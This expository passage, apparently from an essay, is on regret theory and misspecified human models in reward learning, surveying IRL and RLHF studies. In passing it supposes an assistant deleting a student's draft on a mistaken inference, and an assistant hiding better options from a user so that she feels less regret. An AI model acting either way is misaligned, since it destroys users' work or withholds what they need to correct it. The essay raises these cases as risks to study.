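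No theorem of this kind yet covers regret theory. In a summary of their early results, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate named prospect theory and a more realistic account of impatience as the models to study next. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they doubted that anyone could remove every error from a model of human behavior, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

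### Feedback that can carry regret

All of this matters only if the people who supply the data anticipate regret. For that, something must still be uncertain when they choose, and they must expect to care about how it turns out. The types of feedback that developers use differ greatly in this respect:

| Feedback | Is the outcome uncertain? | Who bears it? | Will the chooser learn what the rejected option would have brought? |
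|---|---|---|---|
| Buying insurance | Yes | The chooser | Yes |
| Choosing a route to work | Yes | The chooser | Only if someone reports it |
| Guiding a robot through a routine task | Hardly | The employer | Rarely |
| Comparing two finished answers | No | Nobody | Both are already in view |
| Comparing two pieces of advice about a risky decision | Yes | The person who takes the advice | Rarely |

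Insurance purchases are the most exposed, on all three counts.

Regret aversion can also distort demonstrations under risk, depending on what feedback people expect about the options they reject. A driver who takes a slow, predictable road may never find out whether the motorway was clear that morning, so she can avoid regret by avoiding the motorway. If her phone starts to report how long the other route would have taken, she may change roads even though her values haven't changed. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and used it to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Even with that much data, a learner cannot correct for this effect without information about what the drivers expected to find out.

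People's behavior also changes with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on human models assumed people behave in a fixed way. A driver who sat in a jam last week may avoid that road today because she regretted taking it, and a learner that pools her choices from both weeks will infer an average that describes neither week.

By contrast, a paid rater who compares two finished chatbot answers has little to regret. She can read both, her pay is usually the same whichever she picks, and no later event will show that the other was better. She may worry that a supervisor will check her work, but that is closer to wanting to be able to justify her choice. Most of the data used to train chatbots' reward models has come from such comparisons, so anticipated regret is unlikely to be a major source of error in those models.

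*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless proposes that raters judge an answer by how far it falls short of the best one they can imagine for the same prompt. Like segment regret, this kind of regret measures quality and involves no emotion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that comparing two segments by regret is the same as comparing them by total reward if both start from the same point, run to the end and leave nothing to chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so it may make no difference whether raters compare them by regret or by reward.

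A learner could put less trust in types of feedback that are more exposed to bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier methods that adjust the assumed randomness of people's choices to the type of feedback or the expertise of the person giving it. With such a method, the insurance purchase would count for less, but still as evidence that buying was better for her. The paper also argues that discounting every choice made in a situation discounts the choices of people who avoided the bias, such as a customer who sensibly turned the policy down.

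Imagining someone else's regret may still influence raters when the answers concern a risky decision. Suppose one answer advises the shopper to buy the breakdown policy and the other advises her to save her money. The rater will never own the washing machine, but she can easily picture the flooded kitchen and the shopper's regret at having declined the policy. If the rater prefers the first answer for that reason, the reward model will learn to favor answers that recommend insurance, whichever user is asking.

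## Tests of reward learning from imperfect human choices

No study seems to have trained a reward learner on the choices of people or simulated agents who anticipate regret. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) applies a version of regret theory to the risky choices of language models, but it takes the payoffs as given, so there are no hidden values for a learner to infer. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments in which people or simulated agents depart from expected utility in other ways, such as by giving in to temptation or looking only a few steps ahead.

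### A learner that assumes prospect theory

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct test. It simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. In each scene the robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and 50 random runs of each action showed its range of possible results. A simulated person then compared pairs of actions. Her true reward depended on five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and number of collisions.

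Some of these simulated people maximised expected utility, and others followed prospect theory. The second group gave losses 2.25 or 3 times the weight of gains, and treated a 1 per cent chance as if it were about 6 to 8 per cent in the milder version and 12 per cent in the stronger one. Both learners used the Bradley-Terry formula, but one assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the distortions together with the reward.

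Each learner did best with people who chose the way its model assumed. When people followed prospect theory, the expected-utility learner kept choosing worse actions in new scenes, even as the number of comparisons grew. When people maximised expected utility, the prospect-theory learner did worse because it had to estimate extra parameters that weren't needed to explain their choices. A learner with a regret term would presumably do worse for the same reason with people who feel no regret.

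The results have two limits. The learners were scored against the action the simulated person would choose, distortions included, so a learner could score well by copying her distortions without getting her reward right. The simulated prospect-theory people also behaved exactly as the second learner assumed, which no real person would. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with human participants to future work.

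### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues had earlier built a learner that allows for temptation, the one that could make sense of Alice's walk past the doughnut shop. In its human model, a reward that is $d$ steps away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. If $k$ is 1 and a step is a day, \$100 today beats \$110 tomorrow, which counts for only \$55. But \$110 in 31 days beats \$100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. Such a person can set out for the café and change her mind at the doughnut shop. If she foresees this, she may take a longer route to avoid the shop altogether.

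In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their learner three walks. The walker ended up with doughnuts on two of them and took a long detour to the vegetarian café on the other. A learner that does not model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a mistake. Their learner assigned a 59 per cent probability to her preferring the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

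This agreement is modest evidence because the margin of error includes an even split and the walker was fictional, so the experiment compared the learner with human opinion rather than anyone's actual preferences. Two other experiments show how much those opinions depend on background. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her go to the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of her behaviour. Another 71 people without this background more often suggested that she hadn't known about a nearer branch, that she believed a closed noodle shop was open, or that she simply liked one branch better. An observer who has seen only a single insurance purchase also lacks such background.

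### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether an algorithm could learn the biases instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions, then looked for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

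Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot infer both a person's rewards and how they plan from their choices without some further assumption. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In the first version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and it had to infer the rest. In the second, they gave it no true rewards, but first trained its network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network to fit the person's choices.

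The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds of simulated agent walked through them: an optimal one, two that were prone to temptation, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. Each also had a noisy version that made random errors. To score a learner, the researchers planned optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how often the learner correctly predicted the agent's next move in mazes with new walls.

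| What the learner assumed | Reward earned, average over 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Agent is optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Bias learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Bias learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
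| Bias learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. However, the learner in the last row, which did not assume that the agent was roughly competent, predicted moves better than any of the others but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Accuracy is low for every learner because several moves are often equally good in these mazes, but the contrast is still large.

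When Shah and colleagues replaced the flexible network with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the reward earned from watching the optimal agent rose to 98.1 per cent. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed what it gained by adapting to biases, and that learners would need to compromise between learning biases from data and building in known ones.

### When a bias makes choices more informative

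Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biased people can often be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, if the learner knows the bias. They simulated several kinds of biased agent in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, and calculated exactly what an ideal Bayesian learner would conclude from up to 30 of an agent's actions. For every kind of bias except one, the learner could infer more about the reward from agents with some strength of that bias than from rational agents. The largest gains came from agents that were too optimistic about their luck.

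A rational agent may do the same thing whatever it values. In a driving simulation with four possible reward settings, an agent that planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about its reward. An agent that planned three steps ahead merged under some settings and tried to overtake under others. The learner typically gave the true setting a probability of 25 per cent after observing the seven-step agent, no better than a guess, and 50 per cent after observing the three-step agent.

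Regret can have the same effect. In the earlier example from the model of Cerrone and colleagues, winning a gamble is worth 2.5 to a person. She takes the gamble if she will see the result either way, but declines if declining keeps the result hidden. Without regret she would take it in both cases, and an observer would learn only that winning is worth at least 2. An observer who knows her regret weight can also use her refusal to infer that the value is between 2 and 3.

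The exception in the random problems was a bias based on prospect theory, which changed how the agent valued gains and losses. One possible reason is that Chan and colleagues took the logarithm of each reward, which makes large and small rewards more alike. The exception is a reason not to assume that regret usually helps. All of these benefits also depend on the learner knowing the bias. When a learner wrongly assumed that a biased agent was rational apart from random errors, it often ended up with worse beliefs than it had before it saw any behaviour.

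An approximate human model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the standard model. The learner did better even when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount on later rewards and a fixed planning horizon.

### How an error in the human model reaches the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a human model must be to infer rewards well. They first proved that, for continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to what the learner assumes while the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they thought unlikely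 in practice.

Their second result is a bound on the error. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the probabilities of each action according to the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it, given the true reward. Then, on average over datasets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

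The term on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations the person meets. It is zero if the human model is exactly right. The constant $c$ comes from the theorem's main condition, strong log-concavity. Under this condition, as a reward parameter changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least $c$.

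For the woman who would decline an insurance policy 90 per cent of the time without regret, declining has a true advantage of 2.20 on the learner's scale. If regret lowers her rate of declining to 88 per cent, the learner infers 1.99, an error of about 0.20. If the advantage could lie anywhere from 0 to 2.20, $c$ is 0.09 and the bound limits the error to 0.22. If regret lowers the rate to 60 per cent, the error is 1.79 and the bound is 2.63. This is larger than the whole advantage, so the bound is useful mainly when regret is weak.

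The bound may also not apply. Regret proportional to the shortfall can meet its condition, but a convex regret function can break it. Suppose the unknown parameter is how bad an accident would be for her. With a convex $Q$, each increase in this parameter adds more to her preference for insurance than the one before. While she still rarely buys, the logarithm of her probability of buying therefore rises at an increasing rate, whereas the condition requires it to be concave. Hong and colleagues give a navigation example that also breaks the condition, and warn that relying on the bound in such cases could lead to very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

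Experiments in three small grid worlds tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. An agent could stop at a safe reward or cross dangerous ground to a larger one. Some simulated agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. Further experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from simulated pilots who misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the reward.

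The last test used recordings of ten human players. People tended to neglect gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways, so a learner that modelled them as experts would infer the wrong position for the landing pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then changed the learner's human model in steps from an expert pilot towards this imitation. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

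This is the most encouraging result with real behaviour, but mixing in more of the correct answer improves every aspect of the human model at once, whereas a researcher who adds loss aversion and leaves out regret might improve the model's predictions without bringing the inferred reward closer to the truth. The reward in Lunar Lander also had only one unknown number. The pessimistic theorems of Skalse and Abate allow for reward functions that cannot be distinguished by observing behaviour, while Hong and colleagues assume this problem does not arise.

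### Segment regret

For a stretch of behaviour $\sigma$, Knox and colleagues calculate segment regret, their measure of decision quality, as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the most reward an agent can expect from situation $s_t$ onwards, and $V^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the most it can expect if it first takes action $a_t$. When nothing is left to chance, the sum reduces to the value of the starting point minus the reward collected and the value of the end point. For the agent described earlier that loses a point per step and walks two steps away from its goal, starting five steps from it, this gives −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The preference model is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative segment regret as the score.

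To see whether people judge this way, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of short routes taken by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned \$50 for reaching its destination and lost \$50 if it hit a sheep. Each move cost \$1 or \$2 depending on the road, a coin added \$1 and a roadblock subtracted \$1. The workers learned these rules and drove the van themselves before comparing routes. After the researchers removed people who had not understood the task, 50 people and 1,812 preferences remained. Segment regret gave the preferred route a typical probability of 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the usual model, which adds up the reward within each segment.

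Segment regret also has a theoretical advantage. If people follow the model and a learner has unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, the optimal segments rank highest, because they have zero regret and all others have more. Any reward function that fits the data must therefore make the actions in those segments optimal.

Summed reward offers no such guarantee. For example, people might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. If they compare single outcomes by reward and make no errors, they rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Their rankings therefore don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Under segment regret, they rank both gamble outcomes above the safe one if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9. Under the summed-reward model,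 rankings also don't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. If a learner turns a penalty of 1 per step into a gain of 1, an agent that should hurry to its goal will avoid the goal.

When the researchers trained learners on roughly 20 to 90 human preferences, segment regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving. In simulations of 100 other delivery tasks, segment regret did better at every dataset size, even though each model learned from preferences it had generated itself.

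These findings support the idea that people judge behaviour partly by the quality of the decisions in it. They don't provide evidence about the emotion of regret, because the workers compared someone else's routes, on a map where chance played no part, and nothing they chose could turn out badly for them later. The claim about decision quality also needs care, because without chance the workers could get the same ranking from the points collected and where the van ended up.

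*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies a similar measure to chatbots and reports consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. These gains could come from better credit for promising intermediate steps, even if the raters felt no regret.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Developers have for years assumed, with considerable success, that people judge segments by their summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why this assumption can work even if people actually judge segments by their regret. In that case, the learner's scores approximate the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. It is zero for the best action and negative for the others.

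An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves optimally. The highest total reward it can get from any situation is zero, and it gets that only by taking a best action every time. It also learns faster, because each reward immediately shows whether the last action was good.

Treating advantage scores as rewards can cause errors when the scores are only approximate. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the data, so the best action's score may end up slightly above or below zero. The agent will loop forever if it can find a loop with a positive total, but if every loop has a negative total, it will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Treating advantage as reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and 73 of those changes were in the direction this reasoning predicts. Adding zero-reward steps after the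 end of each task reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Developers usually train a chatbot to give the best single response and ignore later turns of the conversation, so the training program is the same whether they interpret the learned score as a reward or an advantage.

### Training people to fit the model

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery van. They taught everyone the same rewards, then tried to make people compare routes either by summed reward or by segment regret:

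| Method | People per group | Moved towards summed reward? | Moved towards segment regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it on one task, test on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The first method needs the true rewards, which a real developer does not have. The last takes the least effort because it changes only the question. Instead of asking which path people preferred, the researchers asked which had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. The control group's preferences already matched segment regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. The researchers also suspect that calculating segment regret tired people out before the second task.

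Training people to choose as the learner assumed did not always improve the reward it inferred. People trained to compare routes by summed reward did so more consistently, but a learner that assumed summed reward did worse with them than with untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the weakness of the summed-reward model. As in the simulations of Chan and colleagues, the result depended on how much each choice revealed about the reward, as well as on how well the human model predicted the choice.

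In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, neither new question moved people significantly towards its own target. Asking which path people would prefer to start with significantly moved them towards the other target. A developer who rewords a question to reduce the influence of regret would therefore need to check how the new wording affects people's answers.

### When a wrong human model does harm

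A wrong human model did little harm when the bias changed an agent's route to its goal but not the goal itself. Shah and colleagues' exact planner assumed that every agent was nearly optimal, yet it earned at least 96 per cent of the maximum reward after observing overconfident, underconfident or temptation-prone agents that made no random errors. An overconfident agent may take a dangerous route, but the learner can still identify the best square if the agent stops there. When the overconfident agent also made random errors, the same planner earned only 8.7 per cent of the maximum, because it could not treat a random move as a mistake.

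The harm to inference was much greater when the bias changed where the agent ended up. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it cannot see the large one further off, and the standard learner infers that the two are worth about the same. Anticipated regret is more like this kind of bias. When the shopper buys a breakdown policy she would otherwise have declined, she does not go on to reach the option she values more, so the learner observes only the purchase.

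Adding a bias to the human model does not help if it is the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner whose human model includes only temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

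## Whether regret belongs among a person's values

Suppose a learner could work out exactly why the shopper would pay up to £60 for a breakdown policy. She would pay £35 because of how much she minds a repair bill, and another £25 to avoid regretting that she turned the policy down. The developers of her shopping assistant would still have to decide how much value it should place on the policy for her. They could keep the regret and use £60, remove it and use £35, or discount it by counting only part of the £25.

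### The argument for removing regret

The argument for £35 is that a reward model should capture what a person values, and that values concern the outcome she receives, while regret concerns how that outcome compares with an option she rejected. On this argument, developers should filter regret out.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what the model is for. A shop forecasting its sales needs the £60 figure, because that is what she will pay. The premise is most plausible for a model that an assistant uses to act on her behalf, but even then the premise does not settle which figure is right. Most people would rather not spend weeks reproaching themselves, and they are worse off if they do. Regret could therefore count under either meaning of "values", what a person wants or what is good for her.

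The second premise rests on a confusion between regret and the comparison it is about. Regret is itself an unpleasant state that she has to live through, along with the wet kitchen. People also value many things that depend on comparisons. A runner who wants to win a race cares about the other runners' times as well as her own. To exclude regret, we would need to assume that only outcomes taken by themselves can matter to a person. We can't infer this from the utility function $u$, which leaves out comparisons by definition.

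Regret seems to be a loss in addition to the bill, though someone who wants to exclude regret might say that counting both counts the same loss twice, since the shopper regrets declining the policy only because the bill was bad. A neighbour who never had the chance to insure would pay the same bill without the self-reproach, and if we count only the bill, we have to say that the two are equally badly off.

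Even if these objections hold, a learner should not treat regret as part of how bad a repair bill is, because it would then buy cover that nobody had offered her. Separating regret from $u$ is therefore useful even to developers who want to keep regret. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, make a similar point about decision analysis. They call regret the irrational part of preferences but argue that analysts need to measure it whether or not they think people should act on it.

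### The case for keeping regret

Bell's proposal was to describe outcomes more fully. In a common version of regret theory, which Bleichrodt and colleagues also set out, the satisfaction of getting $x$ when the other option would have brought $y$ is

$$u(x) + R\big(u(x) - u(y)\big)$$

where $R$ is negative when the person has missed something better. If utility is proportional to money, a £200 bill that a £60 policy would have covered counts as $-200 + R(-140)$. The same bill counts as $-200$ if there was no policy to buy. Bell suggests in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that expected utility theory, once it includes regret in this way, may become a more convincing guide to what people should choose, as well as a better description of what they do choose.

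Adding feelings to outcomes may make the theory too easy to satisfy, because an analyst could then make any choice look sensible. Regret theory limits this freedom, since $R$ depends only on the difference in utility and must be the same function in every choice. We can also ask people afterwards whether they had the feeling.

In their 1982 paper, Loomes and Sugden argued that if people experience regret, it is not irrational for them to consistently take it into account. They extended this defence to cyclic choices. Bleichrodt and colleagues list Paul Anand and Peter Fishburn among others who have defended regret theory as a guide to choice, and note that its critics reject it because it allows cycles.

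### The money pump

The worked example of a cycle, in which a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, shows how much she could lose to a money pump. Suppose that she holds B and that a trader charges a fee for each exchange, with each fee lowering her utility by 0.15 in every state. She pays to exchange B for A because, even after the fee, A's lead of 1.85 in one state outweighs its deficits of 1.15 in the other two. She then pays twice more, to exchange A for C and C for B. One round lowers her expected utility by 0.45, from 3.33 to 2.88.

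Loomes and Sugden reply that she need not trade for ever, because her preferences depend on the whole set of options. If she can see where the trades lead, she has four options, and the adding-up rule gives them these totals:

| Option | Total |
|---|---|
| Keep B | 1.06 |
| Stop at A, after one fee | 0.77 |
| Stop at C, after two fees | −0.77 |
| Return to B, after three fees | −1.06 |

She keeps B, and the trader earns nothing.

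This reply holds only if she knows in advance which offers are coming. A trader who reveals one offer at a time could collect three fees before she notices that she has B again. Most people would stop there, but software that compared offers two at a time and kept no record of earlier trades might keep trading. So even a developer who wants an assistant to respect its user's regret has a good reason not to let it trade by copying her pairwise choices.

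The money pump is also an argument against cyclic preferences rather than regret itself. When people see the results of both options, regret proportional to the shortfall causes no cycles, so a trader cannot exploit it in this way, though the regret may still be painful.

### How well people predict their regret

The 1982 defence is about feelings that people really have. If the shopper is wrong about how she would feel, she may be paying £25 to avoid regret that she would never feel.

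Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, tested such predictions with a game. Students arranged household products by price in two ways, then chose the arrangement they thought more likely to be correct, winning a \$40 T-shirt if they were right. Students who predicted their feelings expected more regret if the arrangement they had rejected turned out to be correct than if both were wrong. Students who actually lost did not feel more regret in the first case. The researchers found the same error among subway riders, who overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after nearly catching a train than after clearly missing it.

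Gilbert and his co-authors attribute this to people being better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. They suggest that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance" they do not need.

The students who lost in that experiment received a small consolation prize and reported their feelings three minutes later. In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) ran a similar game without the prize and asked about regret immediately. Participants marked their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. Those who imagined a narrow loss averaged 104, while those who experienced one averaged 145. For a wide loss, the averages were 69 for those who imagined it and 66 for those who experienced it.

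The people who had lost narrowly also took fewer risks in a card game that followed, where 78 per cent of them declined to turn over an extra card, compared with 33 per cent of those who had only imagined a narrow loss. However, the researchers excluded 12 of the 30 people who lost narrowly because those 12 doubted that the games were honest or that they would be paid. The 12 reported an average regret of 95, and including them would lower the group's average to about 125, closer to what people had imagined.

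Other studies have found errors in both directions. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) found that people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation felt less regret than they had predicted. In a second study, about coursework marks, people felt slightly more regret than they had predicted. Buchanan, Buchanan and Kadey (2019), in *Predicting with your head, not your heart*, found that students overestimated their regret after losing a game, but only by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The error disappeared when people thought about the decision, instead of their feelings, before predicting.

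*Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making* (Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger gap. In diaries kept for eight days, 108 people expected regret in 70 per cent of their future decisions but felt it in only 30 per cent of those they had made. The two figures come from different decisions, so this is weaker evidence of misprediction than it seems. People who expect regret may also choose more carefully and avoid it, in which case their predictions helped them.

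Fernandez-Duque and Landers describe earlier findings that people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. Both errors make following advice look safer than it is. If a user agrees to buy a policy that an AI assistant recommends, she may therefore want it less than her agreement suggests. An assistant that treats each acceptance as evidence of her values would gradually become too confident in its own recommendations.

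### Regret that a person would feel

These findings suggest a distinction between regret that a person would really feel and regret that she wrongly expects. In the earlier example from the model of Cerrone and colleagues, a gamble has even odds, with 2.5 for winning and nothing for losing, and the alternative is a sure amount worth 1. The person will not learn the gamble's result if she declines it. She expects her regret after losing to equal the full shortfall of 1, which makes the gamble worth

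$$0.5 \times 2.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$$

so she takes the sure amount. If she would in fact feel only 30 per cent of the regret she expects, the gamble is worth 1.25 − 0.15, or 1.10. She would be better off taking it, even if we count every bit of regret she would feel. At 60 per cent it is worth 0.95, and she is right to decline.

An assistant that counted her expected regret would choose the sure amount in both cases, and one that left it out would choose the gamble in both. To choose correctly in both cases, an assistant would have to know how much regret she would actually feel. The experiments don't give a single figure for this, since people sometimes feel more regret than they expect.

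A wrong prediction of regret can still make someone unhappy. If the shopper turns the policy down, she may worry about the washing machine for five years, even if she would have forgiven herself within an hour of a breakdown. An assistant could try to correct her prediction before buying the policy for her. After that, the policy might still be worth buying for her peace of mind, but only if she went on worrying.

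### Purified preferences

Welfare economists face the same problem when they judge policies by what people choose. One common approach is to treat choices as a mixture of true preferences and psychological errors, remove the errors, and use the "purified" preferences that remain. Bleichrodt and colleagues follow this approach when they propose measuring utility without the influence of regret.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise preference purification for assuming that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychological errors merely prevent this agent from acting on those preferences. But a customer in a cafeteria may choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, without reasoning badly or believing anything false. Such a customer has made no error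 whose correction would reveal which food she truly prefers.

Likewise, a shopper may know the price of the policy, the chance of a breakdown and how she would feel afterwards. If she still wants to pay £60, an economist who removes £25 is only assuming that $u$ is her true preference, not correcting a mistake. But if she expects weeks of regret and would feel it for only an hour, she has a false belief about her future, and correcting it requires no assumption about an inner rational agent. The criticism is therefore much stronger against removing regret that people would feel than against discounting regret that they wrongly expect.

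In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an alternative that does not require economists to identify true preferences. It counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice between two options changes with the circumstances, the method leaves them unranked.

Suppose a person's utility is proportional to money and her regret equals the shortfall from what the other option would have paid. If she will see the result either way, an even chance of £30 is worth as much to her as a sure £15. If declining would keep the result hidden, the gamble is worth only £10. Bernheim and Rangel's method would put its value somewhere between £10 and £15. That range reflects the ambiguity in her choices, but it may not be enough for an assistant to decide for her when the sure amount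 is £12.

The method also keeps any effect of regret that does not vary. In the earlier example of preference reversals, the person chose the long shot over the sure £4, although the sure sum had the higher expected utility. When all three options were available, she chose the likely win. She never took the sure sum when the long shot was available, so the method ranks the long shot higher. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude choices if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Evidence that she had badly mispredicted her regret might qualify, but someone would have to decide how large the error must be.

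### A patient and an assistant

A patient with a bad back can have an operation or physiotherapy. The operation has an 80 per cent chance of a full recovery, worth 10 to her, and otherwise has an outcome worth 0. Physiotherapy reliably brings a partial recovery worth 7. If she were not averse to regret, she would choose the operation, which has an expected utility of 8.

Suppose that her regret equals the shortfall, as she expects. If she chooses the operation and it fails, she will know that physiotherapy would have been better. If she chooses physiotherapy, she will normally never find out whether the operation would have worked, but a later test might reveal it. The table also shows what happens when an assistant makes the choice for her:

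| Who chooses, and what she learns after physiotherapy | Operation | Physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, and the operation's result stays hidden | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| The patient, and a test reveals the result | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| The assistant, and she feels no regret | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| The assistant, and she feels half as much, with the result hidden | 7.3 | 7.0 |

If she chooses for herself and the result stays hidden, physiotherapy is better for her. An assistant that learned from this choice and copied it would also give her physiotherapy. But if she would feel no regret about a decision she did not make, the operation is better for her. With the result hidden, this holds as long as she would feel less than about 71 per cent of the regret she would feel about her own choice. The assistant could therefore serve her best by choosing differently from how she would, even though her values are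 the same in both cases.

Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that in regret theory, Loomes and Sugden called $u$ "choiceless utility", the utility a person would get from an outcome if she experienced it without having chosen it. When someone else makes the choice, she may get only this utility.

Handing over a decision may not remove all regret, though. The patient may regret trusting the assistant or not overruling it. If the assistant recommends the operation and asks her to approve it, she is still making a choice, and the findings about bad advice suggest that she may underestimate how much she would regret that choice. In a doctoral thesis, Stager (2010) found that people expected to regret failing at a task less if they failed in a group than if they failed alone, perhaps because they could blame others. This is some evidence that sharing responsibility reduces anticipated regret, but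 working in a group is different from having someone else decide about an operation on one's own back.

She may also feel disappointed, or angry with the assistant. If developers count regret because it is unpleasant, they should count these feelings as well. And some patients want to make such decisions themselves, even if they will feel worse when things go wrong.

It is also hard to predict how she would react to what she learns later. The calculation assumes that she feels no regret about an operation whose result stays hidden. In four preregistered studies, *The One That Got Away* (2022) found that people were more likely to feel regret when they did not see the outcome of the alternative they had rejected. When people choose among many uncertain options, they tend to overestimate the one they almost chose, so seeing its real outcome can be a relief. A patient who imagines that the operation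 would have cured her might feel better if she learned that it would probably have failed. People often want to know what might have been even when the answer brings regret, according to The Psychologist's *We have a strong urge to find out what might have been* (2021).

The easiest way for an assistant to minimise its user's regret might be to hide better alternatives from her. If it chose a poor treatment and never mentioned a better one, she would have nothing to compare it with and would lose the chance to correct the assistant or choose better next time. Developers who include regret in a reward model therefore need a separate rule that the assistant must tell users what they would want to know.

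### When to keep, discount or remove regret

The argument for counting regret among a person's values is strongest when she makes or approves the choice herself and knows how such regret feels. Someone who has twice turned down travel insurance, lost money both times and been miserable for a month has good evidence about her own reactions. If she knows that insurance is poor value on average and still wants it, an assistant that refuses to buy it is replacing her judgement with its developers'. The assistant should still apply her regret only to offers like those she has refused, rather than treat it as a general dislike of losing money.

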